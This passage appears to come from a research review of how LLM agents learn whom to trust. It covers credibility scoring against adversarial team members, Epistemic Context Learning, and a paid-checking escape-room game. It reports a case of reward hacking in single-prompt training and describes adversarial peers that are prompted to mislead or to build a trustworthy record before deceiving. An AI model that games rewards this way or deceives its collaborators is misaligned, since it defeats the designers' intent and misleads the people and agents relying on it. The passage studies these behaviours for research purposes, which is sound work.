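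Ebrahimi and colleagues report a round in which the team chose option C when the right answer was B and received a reward of −1. The table compares the reported scores with those the formula gives for η = 0.1.

| Agent | Contribution | Score before | Score by the formula | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.403 | 0.387 | 0.395 |
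| 4 | 0.4 | 0.456 | 0.438 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.514 | 0.504 | 0.514 |

The reported scores don't fit the printed formula. They closely fit a version that first subtracts an equal share, here 1/5, from each contribution:

S ← S(1 + η(C − 1/5)r).

In this version, an agent that contributes nothing gains credibility whenever the team fails and loses it whenever the team succeeds. The scores also depend heavily on how the judge assigns blame. In the example, Agent 5 proposed the wrong final answer from the start and never revised it, but the judge gave it only an average share of the blame, so it kept the highest score in the team.

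Scores also change slowly. An agent whose contribution to each failed answer was 0.4 would lose 2 per cent of its score per failure, and would take 35 rounds to fall from 0.5 to below 0.25. By contrast, a Beta score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after two bad encounters.

### Results with a majority of adversaries

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models in which three had instructions to introduce subtle errors. They compared a system that used credibility scores with a coordinator that combined the same agents' answers without seeing any scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores raised accuracy from 65 to 75.5 per cent for a Qwen2.5 team whose agents communicated over random links. A Llama 3.2 team whose agents communicated in a chain ordered by their scores improved from 23 to 43 per cent. In the main comparison, the only reported decline was 7 points, for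 a Mistral team answering open-ended research questions.

Simple majority voting did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, and they think the judge made too many mistakes in working out what each agent had contributed to a mathematical argument. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, credibility scoring did better than voting. Its accuracy stayed near 31 per cent as the number of adversaries rose from one to four, while teams that coordinated without scores never exceeded 24 per cent. Random guessing among four options would achieve 25 per cent, so even with credibility scores the team did only slightly better than chance.

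After every question, the system needs a verdict on the team's answer and an estimate of each agent's responsibility for it. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. If the correct answer becomes known, the system could avoid estimating responsibility by checking each agent's own answer and keeping a Beta score for each agent, like those used for sellers. Estimating contributions is more useful for tasks such as research reports, where no single agent's answer is simply right or wrong, but the verdict on the team's answer then also depends on the judge.

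The weakness was clearest in a programming test, where even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. With credibility scores, the team solved at most 16 per cent of 50 sampled problems, while a single Llama agent solved 32 per cent before communicating with other agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a more capable judge could reduce these errors, but acknowledge that it might then be better to give the judge the problem directly.

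## Writing peer profiles and rewarding them: Epistemic Context Learning (2026)

Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility scores depend on a judge that grades every answer. Zhou and colleagues tried to do without one by having a language model infer which peers to trust from their answers to earlier questions. In their method, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), the model writes a profile of its peers before it sees the new question.

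### A record without an answer key

The agent has to answer a new question using its peers' answers to that question and the record of five earlier rounds. In some experiments the peers give only their answers to the new question, and in others they also give their reasoning.

The record doesn't mark which earlier answers were correct. In a sample from Zhou and colleagues, the first question asks for the first day of spring in the United States. Jack picks 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. The other four questions are about an accountant's liability for fraud, a theory of motivation, zinc supplements and a Tang dynasty poem. George is right all five times, but the agent can discover this only by working out the answers itself. Unlike the histories in KAIROS, this record is worth checking, because the peer that was reliable before is also the reliable one in the new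 round.

An agent can find the reliable peer without being very good at the questions. Suppose it gets 55 per cent of four-option questions right, and the four peers always choose four different options, as they do in the sample. If it picks the peer that agreed most often with its own answers over the five rounds, it will find the reliable one about 75 per cent of the time. With ten options and an accuracy of 70 per cent, it will find the reliable one about 98 per cent of the time, because a wrong peer is less likely to make the same mistake as the agent.

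### What models learned from outcome reward alone

Zhou and colleagues began with a simpler version, in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on mathematics questions from Math500 and programming questions from LiveCode. A single prompt contained both the record and the new answers, and the models were rewarded only for a correct final answer.

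Two tests then showed what the models had learned. In the identity flip, the peer with the perfect record answers the new question incorrectly and the other peer answers it correctly. In the all-wrong test, both peers answer incorrectly. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen model after training.

| Questions | What the peers show | Working alone | Normal | Identity flip | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
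| Math500 | Answers only | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| LiveCode | Answers only | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

A model that always followed the peer with the better record would score 100 per cent normally and zero after the flip. With reasoning shown, the flip lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on Math500 only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, and slightly raised it on LiveCode. The model was therefore judging the new answers and making little use of the record. Every Math500 result is a multiple of 1/37, so the test set apparently had only 37 questions, and the Math500 drop amounts to two of them.

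With outcome reward, the model could have earned full reward on every training question by using the record to identify the reliable peer and following it. But it could also earn most of that reward by comparing the two arguments, and it learned to do that instead.

The model also had trouble when both peers were wrong. On Math500, when it saw only the peers' answers, it got two of these 37 questions right, while a copy trained to work alone got 24 right. During training one of the two peers had always been right, so the model could do well by choosing between their answers without solving the problem. It did better when it also saw the peers' reasoning, perhaps because it could spot errors in their arguments, but still worse than it would have done alone.

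### Two stages

ECL prompts the model twice. The model first writes a profile from the record alone, then answers the new question using the profile and the peers' new answers.

In the first stage, the model hasn't seen the peers' new answers, so it can't judge the peers by how plausible those answers look. In the second stage, it knows about the peers' past only from the profile. In one profile, a model credited Tom with five correct answers out of five and John, Jack and Tony with none.

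This change raised accuracy even before any training. On LiveCode with answers only, the Qwen model went from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent and the Llama model from 37.8 to 63.5 per cent.

Training both stages on outcome reward brought smaller improvements over a trained one-stage model. One difficulty is that the final answer is a noisy measure of the profile's quality. Suppose the model answers correctly 85 per cent of the time after naming the right peer and 55 per cent of the time after naming the wrong one, as a later Qwen model did. If it writes one profile of each kind, the better profile will earn the higher reward 38 per cent of the time and the worse one 8 per cent. Otherwise both profiles get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

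### Rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer

Zhou and colleagues therefore added their auxiliary reward, the peer recognition reward, for naming the reliable peer. It applies only to the first stage, where the model has to end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer.

The second stage still gets the outcome reward for its answer. The first stage now gets its own reward for judging peers correctly, regardless of how the second stage uses that judgment. Unlike a bonus for relying on peers, this reward doesn't directly encourage too much trust.

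The table compares three ways of training Qwen 2.5-3B.

| Questions | What the peers show | One stage, outcome reward | Two stages, outcome reward | Two stages, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| LiveCode | Answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

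A model could score 100 per cent by copying the reliable peer, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can solve every problem itself. The differences between the designs are also small on Math500, where the three scores with reasoning correspond to 32, 35 and 37 correct answers. The rise from 64 to 74 correct answers on LiveCode, which seems to have had 74 test questions, is better evidence of a difference.

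### How the same reward failed in one stage

When Zhou and colleagues kept a single prompt and added the new reward to it, accuracy fell in every case. On Math500 it dropped from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent with answers only, and from 86.5 to 75.7 per cent with reasoning. On LiveCode the corresponding drops were from 75.7 to 55.4 per cent and from 86.5 to 82.4 per cent.

The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the designers intended. In a single prompt, the model can see the new answers when it names a peer. During training, the reliable peer was always right in the new round, so the model could earn the reward without using the record, by picking the answer that looked best and naming whoever had given it. Two stages prevent this because the model has to name a peer before it sees the new answers.

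This explains why the reward didn't teach the model to read the record, but not why accuracy fell. To name a peer based on the new answers, the model must decide which answer is right, and it could then submit that answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report an identity flip for this version, which could have shown whether the model was still ignoring the record.

### Results on harder questions

The main experiments used four peers and difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and has up to ten options per question, and GPQA, which covers science and has four options per question. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, and also tested six larger models using only the prompts.

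In the natural setting, the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash and the others were much smaller models. In the adversarial setting, one model wrote all the peers' answers. It was prompted to argue confidently for an assigned option, right or wrong, so a peer's tone did not indicate its reliability.

The table averages the eight models' individual results. The baseline model sees the peers' new answers but not their record. ECL appears in two versions, one that writes a free-form profile and one that has to name the most trustworthy peer.

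| Setting | Questions | What the peers show | Alone | No record | Free profile | Named peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | MMLU-Pro | Answers only | 79.3% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Natural | MMLU-Pro | Answers and reasoning | 79.3% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Natural | GPQA | Answers only | 75.9% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Natural | GPQA | Answers and reasoning | 75.9% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
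| Adversarial | MMLU-Pro | Answers only | 79.3% | 80.7% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial | MMLU-Pro | Answers and reasoning | 79.3% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Adversarial | GPQA | Answers only | 75.9% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| Adversarial | GPQA | Answers and reasoning | 75.9% | 74.7% | 78.4% | 81.3% |

The record helped most in the adversarial setting, where the named-peer version beat the baseline in 31 of 32 comparisons. If four peers choose four different options on a GPQA question, their answers cover every option, so they don't help a model that doesn't know whom to trust. The baseline did no better there than the models working alone, even when it could read the peers' reasoning.

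In the natural setting, the strong peer's good reasoning made it easier to recognise without a record of past interactions. That peer also made mistakes, and was right on 85.6 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 90 per cent of the GPQA questions. When the agent was also Gemini 3 Flash, it had little to learn from a copy of itself, and on GPQA the named-peer version did worse than the baseline.

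With reasoning, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0 per cent on adversarial MMLU-Pro questions when it used a profile, while the larger Qwen 3-30B scored 81.1 per cent without the record. The difference came from the information available to each model, since Qwen 3-30B reached 92.2 per cent when it also used the record and named a peer.

Training had less effect here than in the first experiments. Averaged over the eight conditions, it raised the named-peer version's accuracy from 74.6 to 76.6 per cent for Qwen 3-4B and from 63.1 to 70.6 per cent for Qwen 3-8B. But training also raised Qwen 3-8B's accuracy by 6.9 points when the model had no record, so most of its improvement probably had little to do with trust. The larger models benefited from ECL without training.

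### Does writing the profile help?

The main experiments compared a model with a profile to one without any record. This comparison shows that the record is useful, but not that a model has to summarise it first. Only the mathematics and programming experiments compared one stage with two given the same record.

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in repeated games. The agent, Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds against a scripted partner. Each partner had separate probabilities of choosing the cooperative action and of carrying out its choice successfully, which separates willingness from ability. Both versions of the agent saw the full history and reasoned before acting, but one first rated the partner on eight traits, such as honesty and reliability, and gave evidence for each rating.

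In the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too, the agent fell 65 per cent short of the best possible payoff without a profile and 15 per cent short with one. Writing the profile also made the agent better at judging whether the partner was cooperative, especially when the partner behaved inconsistently.

The content of the profiles also mattered. Abdurahman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. It scored 25.3 without profiles, 29.5 with profiles it wrote itself and 36.5 with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini tended to describe everyone in vague, positive terms, while Qwen3-8B distinguished more clearly between players. Writing profiles may therefore help a model little if they don't distinguish between its peers.

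In the named-peer version of ECL, the prompt limits the profile to a single sentence, written after the reasoning, that names the most trustworthy peer. That sentence gives the second stage no information about how reliable the peer is or whether another peer was almost as good.

### Recognising the right peer and using its answer

Zhou and colleagues measured how often models named the reliable peer in the adversarial setting. On MMLU-Pro with answers only, the five models they tested did so 86.7 to 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The next table gives the results for GPQA, including how accurate the final answer was when the model named the right peer and when it named the wrong one.

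| Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy after naming it | Accuracy after naming another | Questions with another peer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 52.5% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 19 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 85.3% | 66.7% | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 86.1% | 75.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 100% | 66.7% | 3 |

Qwen 3-4B's recognition rate on MMLU-Pro is 96.7 per cent, close to the 98 per cent that an agent could reach by counting how often each peer agreed with it. On GPQA, its rate is 52.5 per cent, well below the 75 per cent that counting could reach. This may be because the model has to judge the answers to five difficult science questions in a single response.

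Naming the wrong peer considerably lowered Qwen 3-8B's accuracy. Harder new questions are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers chose the earlier questions at random and the model named a peer before seeing the new question. For the three larger models, however, the last accuracy figure is based on only three to six questions. Gemini 3 Flash's 66.7 per cent, for example, is two correct answers out of three.

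A correct profile doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In repeated negotiations, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that agents identified a hidden adversary within a few games but still lost agreements because they didn't make the best use of that knowledge. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models a suggested answer and the accuracy of its source. Both moved substantially towards the answer even when the stated accuracy was 0 per cent, which should have ruled the answer out. A second stage may likewise give some weight to a peer whose profile is "0 out of 5 correct".

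Conversely, an agent can find a useful peer and then ignore its answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, only two of which contained evidence for the answer. An algorithm learned from 40 questions which peers were worth consulting, and the researchers then applied this memory to 40 new questions. Agents with the memory consulted peers that had evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. But the quality of their final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, respectively, neither distinguishable from zero. When a Qwen agent disagreed with the peer it had consulted, it switched to that peer's answer only about a quarter of the time.

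### When the trusted peer turns wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated the identity flip with ECL. The table shows the results for adversarial MMLU-Pro questions with free-form profiles and answers only. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often the trusted peer would have to stay reliable for the model to do better with the profile than alone.

| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong | Reliability needed |
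|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% | 33% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% | Any |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 78% |

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points. It could answer 85.6 per cent of these questions alone, so it must have given up many answers it would otherwise have got right. The researchers treat the fall as evidence that ECL works, because a model that ignored the profile would not have been affected. But the fall also shows that relying on the profile is risky, because a peer like the patient imitator could build a perfect record on earlier questions and then mislead the agent on the one that matters.

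The peer recognition reward didn't cause this reliance. The researchers hadn't trained Gemini 3 Flash, and the version in the table didn't ask it to name a peer. Training may have strengthened the habit in the two Qwen models, since their most reliable peer had never turned wrong in training.

GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 points, but it had also gained less from the profile. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it checked the trusted peer's answers more carefully against its own knowledge.

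Except for GPT-5-mini, the models that did better alone needed a more reliable peer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across nine models. The more competent a model was, the more reliable a source had to be to help it, so the same source could improve one model's answers and harm another's. For each of the nine, the best rule considered more than the source. ECL's profile describes the peers but not the agent's own ability.

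### Adding the agent's own answer

To make models more independent, Zhou and colleagues first had them answer the new question alone. In the second stage, the models received this answer and its reasoning along with the profile and the peers' answers. The researchers used the all-wrong test to see whether this helped three larger models on adversarial GPQA questions.

The table averages the results over both versions of ECL, with and without the peers' reasoning.

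| Model | Alone | Normal, ECL | Normal, with own answer added | All wrong, ECL | All wrong, with own answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.4% | 53.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 71.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 83.3% | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.7% | 67.1% |

Adding the agent's own answer therefore recovered about 10 of the 27 points that the models lost when every peer was wrong, and it didn't reduce their average accuracy in the normal setting. In the all-wrong test, it brought them to about the level of the baseline without a record, which averaged 66.7 per cent. But Gemini 3 Flash, which was right 90 per cent of the time on its own, still scored only 58.8 per cent when given its own answer. Zhou and colleagues think that training would also have to include misleading peers. They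 don't report how the remedy affects the identity flip.

An agent whose answer conflicts with a peer's needs to know how reliable it is itself. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that estimates the agent's own reliability the same way it estimates that of advisors. Each advisor's estimate starts at one half, and the memory updates its estimates whenever the agent learns whether an answer was correct. The estimates depend on the type of question, so an agent could rely on itself in one subject and on a peer in another. Updating them requires verified answers, which ECL's record doesn't contain.

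### How much the test sets can show

The test sets had 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the uncertainty of a score p on N questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

At an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for MMLU-Pro and 4.7 for GPQA. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a GPQA score of 90 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 81 to 99 per cent. For a single model, most differences between the two versions of ECL are too small to interpret. Qwen 3-4B's score in one GPQA condition is given as 67.5 per cent in the main results and 62.5 per cent in a later table, a difference of two questions.

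Bowyer and colleagues show that this formula understates the uncertainty on small test sets. Gemini 3 Pro answered all 40 GPQA questions correctly in one adversarial condition, and the formula gives a score of 100 per cent a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. They recommend instead the Beta distribution used for trust scores, which gives a 95 per cent interval from 91 to almost 100 per cent for this result.

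The largest effects are much clearer. Gemini 3 Flash's fall from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent is about nine times its standard error. Using the record in the adversarial setting also helped almost every model, although the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

### One reliable peer, known in advance

Zhou and colleagues designated one peer as reliable in every case. In the adversarial setting, that peer was always right and the other three were always wrong, so even a short record was enough to tell them apart. On MMLU-Pro with reasoning, the named-peer version of Qwen 3-4B scored 87.8 per cent with two earlier rounds and 90.0 per cent with five. Peers that are right 60 or 70 per cent of the time would be much harder to tell apart. The researchers also didn't test a group with no reliable peer in its record, where the named-peer prompt would still make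 the model choose one.

To use the peer recognition reward, the designers must also know during training which peer is reliable. They can control this when they build the peers themselves. In a real team, they would have to estimate it from the peers' past answers, and if they knew which of those answers were correct, counting each peer's correct answers would often identify the best peer without a language model. ECL is most useful when the designers have such information for training but the agent won't have it later.

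A follow-up method uses correct answers throughout. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a numerical memory of each peer and update it after every question with an external verdict on that peer's answer. Apart from a constant, a peer's score for a new question is

score = Σ γᵃ · c · (similarity)²,

where the sum runs over past questions, a is how many updates ago each one was, and γ is a forgetting factor. The value of c is 1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Similar questions count most, so a peer can have a high score in mathematics and a low one in programming. The method also records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, since agreement between two such peers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

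When the record clearly showed that a different peer had become reliable, this memory raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46.2 to 71.1 per cent. When half the record favoured the old peer and half the new one, four of the five models tested did 2 to 4 points worse with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues suggest that future systems should adjust how much they rely on the record according to how clear it is.

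## Measuring trust by what an agent pays to check (2026)

Zhou and colleagues had models name the peer they trusted most, but an agent may not act on the trust it states, and people often don't. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues combined a survey with experiments and found that standard questions about trust were much better at predicting how trustworthy people were than how trusting they were.

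Language models show similar gaps. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of building trust between two copies of a model, such as friendly conversation or a prompt describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust with a questionnaire, with investment games like the trust game, and by how easily one copy could persuade the other. The methods that raised trust most on one kind of measure often had little effect on another, or lowered it.

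In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that eight models from 2024 or earlier rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw ten past predictions from each and had to bet on one or the other, they chose the algorithm more often, sometimes even when the expert had been right 90 per cent of the time and the algorithm only half the time.

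Checking a peer has a cost, so an agent's checks are better evidence of how much it trusts that peer than its stated opinions are. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied repeated games in which an agent has to pay to find out what its partner did. Tit for tat pays to check in every round. A trusting strategy starts the same way, but once its partner has cooperated often enough, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. When checks are expensive enough, trusting strategies can outcompete tit for tat. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, add that trusting strategies can also survive mistakes better, because they miss some accidental defections that would make tit for tat retaliate.

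### The escape-room game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, applied this idea to language models. Four agents must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins and does one of three things in each round:

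- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. It then either endorses the existing answer or adds a different one.
- It can volunteer a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others score zero.

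A check also uses up the agent's turn. Suppose all four agents are alive and one of them spends its first coin on a check in a round when nobody volunteers. It then has a one in four chance of losing its other three coins, so the check costs it 1.75 coins on average.

Agents A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script that determines which games it answers wrong. The others can only infer D's mistakes from a conflicting answer to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

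Some models check more than others whatever their partners do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The stakes are the same for both versions, so a difference in checking should come from the history. Chen measured how many checks the team made per game and what share of those checks were aimed at D's puzzle, excluding games in which D was wrong from both measures.

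### Learning to stop checking

The table shows the average number of checks per game for six models. The last column gives the average score per agent when D was always right.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Score, D always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 3.44 |
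| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.86 |

With a reliable D, Opus went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini was small, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether it was statistically significant.

Little of this reduction concerned D. Multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D gives a rough count of checks on D, which fell from 1.2 to 0.2 a game for Opus and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's drop accounts for only 0.14 of the 2.38 checks it stopped making. The rest had been checks on A, B and C, which were copies of the same model. The number of checks therefore measures trust in the whole team, or perhaps a routine for finishing quickly. One Opus agent explained that earlier games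 had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round.

### What a failure changes

When D had failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 7 per cent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory, and Chen concluded that they respond to a failure by rechecking everyone.

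The results for the Claude models under all the failure schedules are more mixed.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share aimed at D | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
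| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

After a single early failure, Opus checked the whole team more than when D was reliable, but Sonnet's behaviour barely changed. After failures in games 1 and 2, both models singled out D. Opus's checks on D rose from about 0.2 to 1.2 a game, while its checks on the others fell slightly.

An early failure can only prevent trust from forming, but failures in games 4 and 5 test whether a model withdraws trust it has already formed. Both Claude models checked more after these later failures.

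### Two failures together or apart

Suspicion usually faded as D kept answering correctly, but more slowly than trust formed when D never failed. At the end of the eleven games, most models were still checking more than they did with a reliable D.

The timing of the failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D after failures in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent after failures in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent.

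A model that only counts successes and failures would treat the two cases alike from game 6 onwards, because both records then contain two failures and the same number of successes. The Beta system gives D a score of 0.57 before game 6 in either case. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score is 0.61 after failures in games 1 and 2 but 0.56 after failures in games 1 and 5, because the second failure is more recent. A system that forgets should therefore trust D less after the spread failures, but the Claude models trusted it more.

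Part of the difference comes from the games before the sixth. Averaged over all the games that Chen measured, the Beta score without forgetting is 0.58 when the failures are adjacent and 0.61 when they are spread out. Counting successes and failures therefore predicts a difference in the right direction, but one much smaller than the gap between Sonnet's 57 and 24 per cent.

Chen suggests that the summary an agent carries from game to game works like a story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story of an unreliable partner. Alternatively, because nobody announces D's mistakes, the agents may have noticed more of them under one schedule than the other. An agent could also reasonably believe that faults come in clusters, in which case consecutive failures are stronger evidence of unreliability than separate ones. The result is evidence against simple counting, but not against Bayesian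 inference in general.

The order of a partner's successes and failures also affected the models' checking differently. In the last three games, Opus directed 39 per cent of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three correct games, and 55 per cent if the failures had come first. GPT-5.1's share was higher when the failures came later, at 92 per cent compared with 82 per cent when they came first.

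### The price of never trusting

GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 after three failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. Across the schedules with failures, 44 per cent of Gemini agents survived, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Of the Gemini agents' deaths, 99 per cent happened because nobody had volunteered.

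Its three agents also spent heavily on checks, making 5.6 a game in total, which left each with about 2.1 coins. Multiplying this by the survival rate gives 0.9, close to the actual average score. If its agents had survived as often as GPT-5.1's, they would have scored about 1.8, still less than any other model.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is true where delay is dangerous, as in this game. If the team could wait safely, Flash's caution would cost only coins. The volunteer takes all the risk of a wrong password and gets no extra reward, so an agent that holds back may be hoping that another will go first rather than acting out of distrust.

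The scores don't show that forming trust improves performance, either. With a reliable D, the ranking by score exactly matches the ranking by fewest checks. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking much less than the Claude models did, but outscored both because it had never checked much. The best policy also depends on how often partners fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable D and 1.92 after two adjacent failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

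### Is less checking really trust?

Chen considers several other reasons why a model might check less. It might have learned that checks are expensive, but then it should check less regardless of D's record. It might have become better at the puzzles, but these were equally easy in every condition. It might be incautious by nature, but the comparison with its memoryless version controls for that. It might be following an instruction to stop checking in its summary of earlier games, but Chen replies that trust here means recording a partner's history and acting on it.

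The reply about cost is convincing for GPT-5.1, which made nearly three times as many checks after one early failure as it did with a reliable D. It is less convincing for Sonnet, which checked equally often in both cases and reacted clearly only to two or more failures close together.

These results come from five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each failure schedule. All runs used one set of payoffs, simple arithmetic and a partner that didn't respond to the others. The models are no longer current. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6*, reported newer releases from both companies in September.

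The method also needs a model that would check a stranger. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent going back to a source unprompted to test a peer's factual claim. Those agents may have trusted their peers, or checking may never have come up as an option, whereas the escape room's rules offer it in every round.

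Even a good measure of trust doesn't show whether the trust is justified. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this with 324 scenarios whose probabilities and costs are known, so the best decision at each of three stages can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top performer of seven models, made the best decision at all three stages in 314 scenarios.

The other six often bought checks that weren't worth the price. In one scenario, all six bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test. But in 14 of 15 other scenarios, it chose an option that saved a little at the start but revealed less about its partners, and the information it missed was worth more than the saving. Judged only by the number of checks it bought, it would seem too suspicious, but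 it also neglected a cheaper way to learn whom to trust.

### Trust or Check: users who can monitor AI systems

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used the same definition of trust to study whether people who use AI systems will monitor the companies that make them. In their model, a user and a creator meet for ten rounds. The creator always makes either a safe system or an unsafe one. The user can adopt the system or refuse it, and can pay ε to find out whether it was safe. The table gives the user's average payoff per round with the values used in most of their simulations.

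| User's strategy | Safe creator | Unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat: adopt at first, check every round, refuse after an unsafe one | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Trusting: tit for tat until three safe rounds in a row, then adopt and check a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Distrusting: tit for tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then refuse and check a quarter of the time | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε |

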